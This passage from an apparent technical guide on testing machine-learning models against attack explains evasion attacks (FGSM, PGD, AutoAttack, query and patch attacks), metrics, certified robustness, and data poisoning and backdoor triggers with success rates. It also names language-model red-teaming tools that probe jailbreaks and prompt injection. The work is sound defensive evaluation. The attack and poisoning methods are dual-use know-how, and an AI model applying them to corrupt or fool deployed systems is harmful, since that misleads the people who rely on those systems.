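The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library, can supply the attacks. IBM released it in 2018, and a branch of the Linux Foundation now maintains it. ART contains evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks, along with defences such as filters that clean the inputs and methods for training a model on attacked examples. The tester first wraps the model in an ART object, which gives every attack the same way to request predictions and, for white-box attacks, gradients. The tester can then choose an attack, set its budget and pass in the pictures with a few lines of code. ART has no job queue and keeps no history of runs, so it works well with Dioptra, where a task can call an ART attack. It is also easy to run an ART attack on its default settings, which may be too weak for the model being tested.

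Armory users start from a whole scenario, set out in a configuration file that lists the data set, model, attack, defence and metrics. Armory runs the combination in a container, which is a sealed package of software that behaves the same on any machine. Two Six Technologies built it for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The design suited GARD because some teams built defences, others tried to break them, and both needed identical conditions. Armory's scenarios include classifying satellite images, recognising speech and detecting objects in scenes from a driving simulator. It suits other testers only when a scenario resembles their own problem. GARD ended in 2024, and anyone who adopts Armory now should expect to do some of the maintenance.

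Some of this work continues in the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a Pentagon programme that develops test software for military projects, laboratories, companies and universities. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* lists JATIC among the products of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon has since renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, as Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported on 18 November.

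JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes HEART, JATIC's attack library, as a curated subset of ART for defence use. It covers attacks along three dimensions: whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make, and whether they are white-box or black-box. HEART also has a graphical front end for people who write little code. One of its guides, JATIC's *How to Simulate White Box Attacks*, demonstrates an attack that can alter the whole picture, then one confined to a patch. The exercise takes under ten minutes, which is enough to learn the tool but gives little indication of how a model would fare in a serious test. The patch attack is close to what the authority's landowner would do with printed sheeting, but the authority would still have to add its own rules about printable colours, sun angles and keeping clear of the building works.

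HEART connects to other tools through MAITE, a set of agreed interfaces. MIT's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) specifies the minimum that each part of a test must provide. An image classifier must accept a batch of pictures and return a score for every class. A data set must return any requested picture with its label and some descriptive data. An augmentation takes a batch and returns an altered one, and it can record what it changed, such as the angle of a rotation. To compare classifiers from three suppliers, the authority could write a thin wrapper for each and use the same test code for all of them, even if the suppliers had used different numerical libraries.

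A tester still has to check that the interface gives the simulated attacker the same access a real one would have. The MAITE interface for a classifier guarantees scores but not gradients. Scores are enough for many black-box attacks, but a white-box attack needs access to the underlying model. The interface can also return more than the attacker would see. For example, the authority's public demonstration page returns only the top class, so a tester simulating an attacker on that page has to remove the other scores first.

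JATIC's *MAITE Interoperability* shows how to use MAITE with NRTK, a tool that makes realistic changes to images, like those a camera or other sensor might cause. These changes are not attacks, so a good result with NRTK is evidence only of non-adversarial robustness. Running NRTK and the attacks through the same code would still let the authority see whether its classifier has trouble with hazy photographs in general or only with photographs that someone has altered on purpose.

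Testing language models requires different tools because their inputs are mostly text and the tester can often only query the model. NVIDIA's garak works much like a scanner that checks a computer network for known security holes. Its probes are ready-made sets of hostile prompts that test for jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaks of training data and other problems. It typically sends each prompt several times. A detector, which may be a simple word search or another model, then checks each answer for failure, and garak reports the failure rate for each probe.

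Microsoft's PyRIT lets testers assemble their own attacks. They choose a target and an objective, add converters that reword, translate or encode the prompts, and pick a scorer to judge the answers. PyRIT can also have a second language model carry out the attack over several turns, adapting it to the target's replies. This is closer to what a human attacker does, but each run may go differently, which makes it harder to compare two models.

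Both tools mainly count successful attacks. To measure utility under attack, a tester also needs legitimate tasks whose results software can check, such as those in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. Many of the tools' probes concern misuse, so a scanner's overall failure rate is a poor measure of degradation.

| Tool | Data | Attack families | Access needed | Metrics | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
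| Dioptra | Anything the tester's Python code can handle | Those the tester plugs in | Depends on the attack | Any number the code records | Release 1.1.0 in May, with development continuing |
| ART | Images, tables, audio, video | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference | White-box or black-box | Some robustness measures; the tester computes accuracy | Open source, under the Linux Foundation |
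| Armory | Images, video, audio | Mainly evasion and poisoning | Set by the scenario, often white-box | Accuracy with and without the attack, size of the change | GARD has ended |
| HEART with MAITE | Images | Evasion, a subset of ART | White-box or black-box | Accuracy and other metrics that fit MAITE | Part of JATIC |
| garak | Mainly text | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks | Queries | Failure rate for each probe | Open source, from NVIDIA |
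| PyRIT | Text, some images and audio | Jailbreaks, prompt injection | Queries | Share of attempts that the scorer counts as successes | Open source, from Microsoft |

For a dozen runs by one careful person, ART and a script under version control are probably enough. Dioptra takes some effort to set up, but it is worth it when several people share the work, when an outsider will have to check it, or when the list of runs is long, which tends to happen very quickly.

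### Planning the runs

The first run should have no attack. It gives the clean accuracy, which the authority can compare with the figure the supplier declared. If the supplier declared 95% and the baseline run gives 71%, the likely cause is a simple setup mistake, such as colour values on the wrong scale or class names in the wrong order, and there's no point in running attacks until the tester has found it. A second quick check is to run each attack with a budget of zero. The result should match the baseline exactly. If it doesn't, the attack code is altering the pictures in a way the budget doesn't control.

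The next step is to run the attack at several strengths, because the result at a single budget can be uninformative. The authority's claim concerns sheeting over at most 5% of the ground, so it might try 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. A short trial on fifty pictures would show whether these values are sensible. If accuracy is already zero at 1%, the other four runs will add nothing, and the tester should try smaller patches.

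The tester then repeats all this with each defence in place, including the baseline, because a defence can lower clean accuracy. Suppose an undefended classifier scores 95% without an attack and 40% under one, and a defence changes these figures to 88% and 70%. The degradation falls from 55 points to 18. Another defence might give 60% and 50%, a degradation of only 10 points, but the classifier is less accurate than with the first defence, both with and without an attack. A classifier that answers "forest" to every picture shows no degradation. Comparisons between defences therefore need the clean and robust accuracy as well as the difference between them.

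With three models, four attacks, five strengths and three defences, the plan looks like this:

| Part of the plan | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on defended models | 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 | 180 |
| Attacks on undefended models | 3 × 4 × 5 | 60 |
| Baselines for defended models | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| Baselines for undefended models | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 252 |

If each run takes 20 minutes on one GPU, the whole plan takes 84 hours. A tester working by hand would have to enter new settings every 20 minutes, and mistyping the settings for one run in fifty would spoil about five results without the tester knowing which. In Dioptra, the tester can write one entrypoint with the model, defence, attack and strength as parameters, then submit all 252 jobs to the queue with a short Python loop. The tester can also reuse saved artifacts, so even if every defence requires its own training, the tester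 trains only 12 classifiers.

Even with automation, the plan can become too large. A fifth attack would add 60 runs, and a fourth model would add 84. Repeating every attack run with three random seeds would bring the original plan to 732 runs. The tester will eventually have to leave something out, and some things are much safer to cut than others.

The safest way to reduce the number of runs is to use attacks that search for the smallest damaging change, such as HopSkipJump, because a single run gives the robust accuracy at every budget. If one of the four attacks is of this kind, it needs 12 runs instead of 60, and the plan shrinks from 252 runs to 204. These runs may be slow, however. Debenedetti and colleagues measured a typical 3,591 queries per image, and at that rate one pass over 400 images takes about 1.4 million queries.

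It is also fairly safe to drop models that nobody intends to use. It is riskier to try all the attacks on an undefended model and keep only the strongest for the defended ones. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Fenaux and colleagues, the transfer attacks that did best against undefended targets were not the ones that did best against defended targets, so screening on undefended models would have discarded the attacks that did more damage to the defended models.

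The plan runs the same four attacks against every defence, so it includes no adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around one particular defence. Someone has to study each defence and write its adaptive attack by hand. Until then, the 180 results for defended models are likely to overstate robustness more than any other results in the table. The plan also leaves out attacks that combine two methods, as well as poisoning, which requires corrupting a different share of the training data and retraining the classifier for each attack strength. I would rather a tester drop two of the five strengths than the adaptive attacks, because it is easier to estimate missing points on a curve than the effect of an attack nobody has written.

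### New government platforms in 2026

US agencies announced two new evaluation platforms in 2026, and only one of them is meant to test models under attack.

The other, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), measures ordinary performance. The programme's road map (NIST, 2026) describes a closed environment for testing outside developers' models on unseen data. Secrecy matters because a model that was trained on the test questions will score too well. AITE started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, and the evaluation period began in August. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks come from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and use models that process both images and text. NIST plans to add many more tasks in four phases and to publish a ranking with scores and measures of uncertainty.

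The road map includes no attacks, so AITE can at best supply an independent baseline for someone testing how a model holds up against an attacker. A model at the top of its ranking might still fail completely under an evasion attack. Even the baseline may not carry over to other work, because NIST's *FAQs* warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks while AITE has so few of them. The programme also accepts data sets, so an organisation like the planning authority could in principle offer its photographs and learn how leading models do on them. However, NIST will take only a very limited number of new tests in the first phase.

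MYSTIC DEPOT is the platform that would include attacks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for proposals in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* reports that they want software that can assess any supplier's AI system against the government's own criteria, on ordinary networks, classified networks and computers with no outside connection. The software must support automated red teaming with "adversarial prompts and attack patterns" and simulate poor network connections and other operational stress. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) takes the red-teaming requirement to mean testing whether an enemy's AI can hijack or confuse friendly models.

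The mention of prompts suggests that language models and agents are the main concern. "Attack patterns" could also cover much else, such as patches on vehicles or corrupted training data, but the phrase requires very little of a supplier. A wider list was available in DARPA's *SABER Proposer Day presentation* (2025), for a programme on red-teaming AI in military operations, which marks eight points of attack between the sensors and the running model. Proposals for MYSTIC DEPOT were due on 24 March 2026. Its value as a test of robustness, like Dioptra's, will depend on which attacks it includes, and the request leaves most of that choice to the eventual supplier.

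## Measuring the effect of altered inputs

Testers choose which attacks to run on a test platform, and attack libraries offer dozens. Most evasion attacks on images are variations on one method, in which an attacker who has the model's gradients adjusts the picture to raise the loss while keeping the parameters fixed. Training instead adjusts the parameters to lower the loss while the pictures stay the same.

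### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and two colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one number for each colour value in the picture. A positive number means that raising the value slightly would raise the loss, and a negative number means that lowering it slightly would. FGSM uses only the signs of these numbers and moves every value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. With a budget of 0.03 and gradients of +3, −0.1 and +0.4, the values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.99 become 0.53, 0.17 and 1.00, with the last capped at the maximum of the scale. If the loss were linear in the colour values, no attack with the same $L_\infty$ budget could raise it more.

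Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, ran FGSM on a small network that reads the MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Budget ($L_\infty$) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 16.5% |

The model loses 2.4 points when the budget rises from 0 to 0.05, and 23.3 points when it rises from 0.20 to 0.25. People could still read the digits at every budget.

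FGSM needs white-box access and one gradient per picture, so it is very cheap. But the loss of a neural network is not a straight line, and one long step can jump over a damaging picture that lies closer to the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a new gradient after each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

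Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ is the projection, which replaces any picture outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. Under $L_\infty$, it adjusts each value separately. Suppose a red value starts at 120, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. After four upward steps, it reaches 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then changes sign, the value drops to 126, which FGSM could not produce.

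PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and testers repeat it from several such points. They count the attack on a picture as successful if any of the attempts works. With 100 steps and five starts, PGD computes 500 gradients per picture, compared with one for FGSM.

Podder and Ghosh, in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared these attacks on a small MNIST network. Accuracy fell to 10% under FGSM, 2% under the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start) and 1.35% under PGD. The PGD result isn't fairly comparable with the other two, because the paper's measurements of image quality imply that PGD's changes were nearly three times as large as FGSM's, while the basic iterative method's were about the same size as FGSM's. Only the difference between 10% and 2% therefore shows the benefit of taking many steps.

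### AutoAttack

A tester who uses PGD has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice makes the model look robust. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes it as a "parameter-free ensemble" of four attacks:

- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that sets its own step size, shortening the steps when progress stalls. It raises the cross-entropy, which is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training.
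- APGD-DLR searches in the same way but uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that pushes the picture into another class, and the tester then checks whether that change fits the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps the ones that help.

The second loss is useful because cross-entropy can become almost flat when a model is very confident, and a flat loss gives the attacker no direction. If $z_y$ is the model's raw score for the correct class and $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}$ are its scores from highest to lowest, the ratio is:

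$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Scores of 6 for the correct class, 4 for the next and 1 for the third give a ratio of −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 greatly raises the model's confidence but leaves the ratio at −0.4. The ratio turns positive once a wrong class has the highest score.

A picture survives AutoAttack only if all four attacks fail on it, so each attack needs to try only the pictures that earlier ones didn't fool the model on. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this in *RobustBench* with 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and a defended model. The model classified 46 of the unaltered pictures correctly. APGD-CE fooled it on 19 of those, leaving 27, or 54% of the original 50. APGD-DLR then fooled it on one of the 27, lowering accuracy to 52%. Accuracy under ordinary PGD was 58%. *Auto-ART* reports that when Croce and Hein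 ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences, they found that earlier evaluations had overstated robustness, often by more than ten points.

AutoAttack needs full access to the model and is not tailored to any particular defence. MeanSparse, a defence that flattens small variations in a network's internal features, had the highest AutoAttack score in all four of RobustBench's main rankings. An adaptive attack then lowered those scores by between 2.2 and 3.2 points, and MeanSparse lost first place in all four rankings. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for example, RobustBench records a fall from 75.28% to 73.10%. The adaptive attack still used APGD, but it computed gradients as if a smoother operation had replaced the flattening. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) relies only on AutoAttack and therefore still describes MeanSparse as the most robust.

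### Attacks that only send queries

An attacker without access to gradients has to rely on the model's outputs. The attacker could estimate a gradient by changing each input value slightly and measuring how the scores change, but a single PGD step on a CIFAR-10 image would then take thousands of queries. Square Attack needs far fewer. It picks a square region at random, shifts each of the three colours in that region up or down by the full budget, and sends the result to the model. If the change reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, the attacker keeps it, and otherwise discards it. The squares become smaller as the search continues.

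Unlike attacks that require a score for every class, HopSkipJump needs only the model's top label. It starts from a picture that the model labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of something else, and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change. It then sends the model many slightly different copies and uses their labels to estimate which way the boundary between the classes runs. It takes a step based on that estimate, then moves the picture towards the original again. With each round, the picture gets closer to the original while the model still labels it wrongly.

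Query attacks work on models that hide their gradients or have none, but they often find less than white-box attacks do. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, tested a CIFAR-10 model whose internal state starts at random for every prediction. The model's clean accuracy was 86.81%, and all the attacks had a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
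|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack's version for randomised models (mean of five trained models) | 76.63% |
| Transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues' headline result is 76.63%, but the model's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. Images prepared on a different network, with no access to this one, did more damage than any of the direct attacks. A white-box attacker could have used the same images, so the direct attacks must have missed them. The PGD results level off after 50 steps, but that doesn't show there was little left to find. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

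### Printable patches

The landowner with printed sheeting can't adjust every pixel, but can change the covered ones as much as the printer allows. The sheeting also has to work in photographs that nobody has taken yet. An attacker therefore optimises one patch over many pictures and viewing conditions:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[L\big(f(A(x,p,t)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The function $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into the picture $x$ under conditions $t$, which include the patch's position, angle, size and brightness. In each round the attacker picks some pictures and conditions at random, averages the gradients with respect to the patch, uses the average to update the patch, and replaces any colour that the printer can't produce.

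Designing the patch requires gradients from the target or a substitute, a collection of similar pictures, and a reasonable simulation of the camera and printer. The tester should also measure success on pictures that weren't used to design the patch. The result doesn't show how well patches of other sizes would work, or what would happen in conditions outside the simulation, and a digital test doesn't replace one with real sheeting.

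Any patch hides part of the picture, so the planning authority needs a control. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% with plain grey sheeting and to 62% with the optimised pattern. Covering the ground accounts for 5 points of the 33-point drop, and the pattern accounts for the other 28.

### Which figure to use

Most classifier tests end with two numbers, the clean accuracy $c$ and the robust accuracy $r$. The absolute drop is $c - r$, in percentage points, and the relative drop is $(c-r)/c$. Testers may also report the attack success rate among inputs that the model first classified correctly. Take two models that face the same attack with the same budget:

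| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy | 41% | 40% |
| Absolute drop | 51 points | 30 points |
| Relative drop | 55% | 43% |
| Attack success rate among inputs first classified correctly | 55% | 43% |

The last two rows agree because the tester attacked only the pictures that the model had classified correctly and counted the rest as wrong, as Inkawhich's code does. If the tester attacks the rest too, the model may classify a few of them correctly by chance, and the two rates will then differ slightly.

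Robust accuracy measures how often the model is right when every input is under attack. A is ahead by one point, which may be chance, depending on the size of the test set. Clean accuracy measures how often the model is right when there is no attack, and A is far ahead. The absolute drop estimates how many extra errors an attack would cause, which is 510 per thousand inputs for A and 300 for B. The attack success rate shows how likely an attacker is to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

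B looks better on both the drop and the success rate because it had fewer correct answers to lose. If attackers alter a tenth of the inputs, A gets 86.9% right overall and B gets 67.0%, and A stays ahead whatever share they alter. The success rate is much more useful for comparing attacks on one model, since the number of correct answers before each attack is the same.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) bases its metrics on two curves. The first plots accuracy against the perturbation budget and describes the model. The second plots accuracy against the attacker's effort, such as the number of steps or queries, and mostly describes the attack. If accuracy is still falling at the end of the second curve, the tester stopped the attack too early.

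### Object detectors

An object detector locates and classifies the objects in an image, returning a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Plain accuracy is unsuitable because an image may contain any number of objects, including none, so the usual metric is average precision.

The tester first decides which boxes are right. A box counts as right if it has the correct class and overlaps a real object well enough. A common rule is that the area the two share must be at least half of the area they cover together. If two boxes match the same object, only the more confident one counts. The tester then sorts all the boxes by confidence and goes down the list. Each time a right box appears, the tester notes the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are right. Average precision is the sum of these values divided by the number of real objects. (Many programs smooth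 the values slightly before averaging.)

Suppose the test pictures contain four building sites, and the detector's boxes, ranked from highest to lowest confidence score, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The precision is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4 at the three right boxes, and the site the detector missed contributes zero. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 0.69. Under attack, the list becomes right, wrong, right, wrong, and the average precision falls to (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.42.

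Average precision uses confidence scores only to rank the boxes, so it can hide a successful attack. If an attack lowers every score from about 0.9 to about 0.3 but keeps the order, average precision stays the same, while an operator who ignores boxes below 0.5 sees none of them. Averaging over classes can also hide damage. If a detector handles ten classes and an attack takes stop signs from 0.80 to zero, the mean falls by only 0.08. It is therefore sensible to report the attacked class separately, along with the share of its objects the detector still finds at the operator's threshold.

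### RobustBench in 2026

The table lists the leading classifiers on RobustBench alongside some earlier ones, tested against untargeted $L_\infty$ attacks. Each robust accuracy is the lowest reported to RobustBench for that classifier, whether from AutoAttack or an adaptive attack.

| Data set and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.00% | 100% |
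| | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 37.5% |
| | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 27.7% |
| | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 (best) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended | 76.52% | 0.00% | 100% |
| | Engstrom and colleagues, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% | 53.3% |
| | Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 44.3% |
| | Xu and colleagues, 2024 (best) | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24.1% |

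The best models have improved considerably since 2019, including on unaltered pictures. Still, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify more than a quarter of the pictures. The ImageNet model gets about two-fifths of its pictures wrong when the attacker has a budget of 4/255.

The RobustBench ranking has also stopped changing. In July 2026, Bunzel found that its newest model dated from 2024. According to Croce and colleagues, a model must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same answer every time, and run no optimisation while it classifies. Defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder. The rules are reasonable for a standard test, but they exclude some newer work, including Habibi and colleagues' randomised model, so first place on RobustBench is the best result only among models that meet them.

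### The price in clean accuracy

Most of the leading models get their robustness from adversarial training. At every training step, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the current images and trains the model to label the altered versions correctly. This takes a lot of data and computation. Habibi and colleagues estimate that the best CIFAR-10 model required 300 million different training images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

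Defending a model usually lowers its clean accuracy too. Bunzel compared 186 defended models with undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture. The defended models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The CIFAR-100 figure falls to 14.0 if only pairs with identical architectures are counted. These averages include many old models. A buyer today would compare the best defended model with the best undefended one, and the difference there is 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 (93.68% against 99.5%) and 12.4 on ImageNet (78.62% against 91.0%).

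Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If every error costs the same, a defence pays when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

$$p^{*} = \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta c + \Delta r}$$

where $\Delta c$ is the clean accuracy that the defence costs and $\Delta r$ is the robust accuracy that it gains. The undefended CIFAR-10 model in the table is a WideResNet-28-10. The most robust model with that architecture in Croce and colleagues' tables scores 92.16% clean and 67.73% under attack, so the defence pays once attackers alter 3.7% of the inputs. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best defended version scores 64.02% and 34.96%, and the break-even share is 26%. Few systems face that many attacks, although one successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary error.

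Training a model to be more robust can reduce its clean accuracy much more than it improves its robust accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that training one CIFAR-10 model against a larger perturbation budget in the later stages cut its clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%, while its robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.72% to 50.91%.

Defended models may also do worse in bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model got 74.4% right, and the three defended ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, but an average gain would be of little use for an aerial-image classifier in a foggy region.

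### Certified robustness

Attacks can give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound. A certificate proves that no change within a set budget can alter the model's answer for a given picture. The best-known certification method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019.

Smoothing turns a classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. To classify a picture, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each, and returns the most common answer:

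$$g(x) = \arg\max_{k}\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=k\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p$ be the probability of the most common answer. An attacker who changes the picture by an $L_2$ distance $d$ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by $d$. If $d$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the answers can't change much whatever $f$ does. In the worst case the probability falls to

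$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The answer is safe while this stays above one half, which gives a certified radius of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.90$, the radius is 0.32. A change of 0.2 to the input could reduce the probability to 68% at worst, so the answer would stay the same.

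Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower bound. The guarantee therefore holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9% per picture. It covers every attack within the radius, including those not yet invented, but it applies to $g$, not the original $f$.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. If the model gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies, the tester can certify a radius of at most 0.62 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to 0.95, and certifying 400 pictures takes 40 million runs of the model. Fenaux and colleagues consider provable defences, including smoothing, often impractical for this reason. More noise gives larger radii for the same $p$, but it makes the pictures harder to classify, so clean accuracy usually falls.

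The guarantee also covers only small changes. An $L_\infty$ change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture has an $L_2$ size of 1.74, so a radius of 0.5 doesn't cover it. Printed sheeting over 5% of an aerial photograph can amount to an $L_2$ change of 50 or more, so certificates of this kind don't help the planning authority.

Where a certificate applies, combining it with an attack gives a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy. The lower bound is the certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that $g$ classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the budget. Suppose this is 480 out of 1,000, and the strongest attack on $g$ with the same $L_2$ budget leaves 620 correct. The true robust accuracy on these pictures is then between 48% and 62%, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong. For the other 140 pictures that survived the attack, no damaging change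 was found, but none was proved impossible. A supplier's claim of at least 45% is therefore supported and a claim of at least 65% is false, while a claim of at least 55% can't be settled until someone finds a better attack or a tighter proof.

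## Measuring the effect of corrupted training data

Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, take more time and resources to test than evasion attacks. The planning authority assumed in its threat model that the landowner could not alter the training data. That would no longer be true if the authority began to retrain its classifier on photographs from residents, because the landowner could send some too.

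### Training the models

Poisoning takes place before a classifier exists, so to measure its effect, a tester has to corrupt the training data, train a new model on it, and compare that model with one trained on clean data. An evasion test can use a single saved classifier, and 400 pictures give 400 results.

Two models trained on the same clean data differ because training starts from random parameters and usually goes through the pictures in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. The tester therefore first trains several clean models that differ only in their seeds. If five of them score between 94.6% and 95.4%, a single poisoned model that scores 94.7% shows no measurable damage, since a clean model could easily have scored the same.

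Next, the tester decides how many pictures the attacker may add or alter, how large the changes may be, and whether the attacker may attach false labels. A script builds the poisoned data under these rules, and the tester trains on it with the same seeds and settings as before. Choosing new pictures to poison for each seed is worthwhile, because some pictures are more effective as poison than others. Finally, the tester runs all the models, clean and poisoned, on the same test pictures.

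To test three amounts of poison with five seeds each, the authority would train 15 poisoned models and five clean ones. At four hours per model on one GPU, training would take 80 hours for a single attack. Testing a defence that works during training would double that time, because the authority would have to train all 20 models again with the defence in place.

### What to measure

When the attacker wants the model to get worse at everything, testers measure the drop in clean accuracy, which is the average for the clean-trained models minus the average for the poisoned ones. If the averages are 95% and 88%, poisoning lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. An ordinary test set is enough to reveal this damage if the tester has clean models for comparison.

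In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a wrong answer on particular inputs, such as one aerial photograph of a building site. Clean accuracy is nearly useless for detecting this, since a single photograph barely affects it. The tester instead measures the share of trials in which the chosen photograph gets the answer the attacker wanted. This kind of poisoning takes the most computation to test, because each training run gives only one success or failure per target, so a hundred trials with one target each take a hundred runs.

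Testers should measure both a backdoor's attack success rate when the trigger is present and the model's accuracy when it is absent. After training one model with a backdoor, they can add the trigger to every test picture and get hundreds of results from that model. They should also run the clean-trained models on the same pictures as a control, like the plain grey sheeting in the patch test.

Suppose the clean-trained classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 ordinary test pictures right and the poisoned one gets 9,450, so poisoning has lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The tester then adds a small yellow square, the trigger, to 1,000 pictures of building sites. The clean-trained classifier still gets 940 right, while the poisoned one gets 20 right and labels nearly all the rest "forest". The poisoned classifier has learned an extra rule, that a yellow square means forest, which barely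 changes its answers on ordinary pictures.

Even a test set with a few triggers in it would hardly reveal the problem. If a share $q$ of the inputs contains the trigger, overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-q)\,a + q\,b$$

where $a$ is the accuracy without the trigger and $b$ the accuracy with it. With $a = 94.5\%$, $b = 2\%$ and one triggered picture in a thousand, $A$ is 94.4%. The backdoor's failures lower overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, although it works 98% of the time.

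### How test conditions change the result

Early papers on poisoning reported high success rates, but each used its own models, data and training settings. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four attacks under roughly their original conditions, then tested them on a common benchmark.

One of the four, feature collision, shows how an attacker can poison a model without false labels. The attacker takes an ordinary picture $x_b$, say of a frog, and searches for a slightly altered version $x$ that looks to the network like the target picture $x_t$, say of an aeroplane:

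$$\min_x\; \lVert h(x)-h(x_t)\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert x-x_b\rVert_2^2$$

Here $h$ gives the network's internal description of a picture, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours staying close to the original frog picture. The altered picture keeps its correct label, "frog". A model that learns to call it a frog is likely to call the aeroplane a frog too.

The benchmark allowed changes of at most 8/255 to each colour value and chose the target and the pictures to alter at random. In its transfer-learning tests, the victim took a network already trained on other pictures and trained only its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. In the other test, the victim trained a network from scratch on data that included 500 poisoned pictures. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10, including those of two newer attacks.

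| Attack | Original conditions | Transfer learning, attacker knows the network | Transfer learning, unknown network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
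| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26% |

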